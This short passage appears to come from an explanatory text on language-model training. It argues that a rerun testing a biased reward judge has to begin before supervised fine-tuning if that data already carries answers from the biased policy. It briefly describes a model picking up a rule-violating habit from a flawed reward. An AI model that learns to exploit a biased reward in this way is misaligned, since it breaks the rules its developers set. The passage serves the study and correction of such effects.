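The rerun also has to start early enough. If the supervised data already includes answers from a policy trained with the biased reward, a new run that starts after supervised fine-tuning will begin with a model that already has the habit. Correcting the reward might then hardly reduce violations, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the judge wasn't responsible. To measure the judge's full effect, the developer would have to replace those answers and repeat the supervised stage as well.
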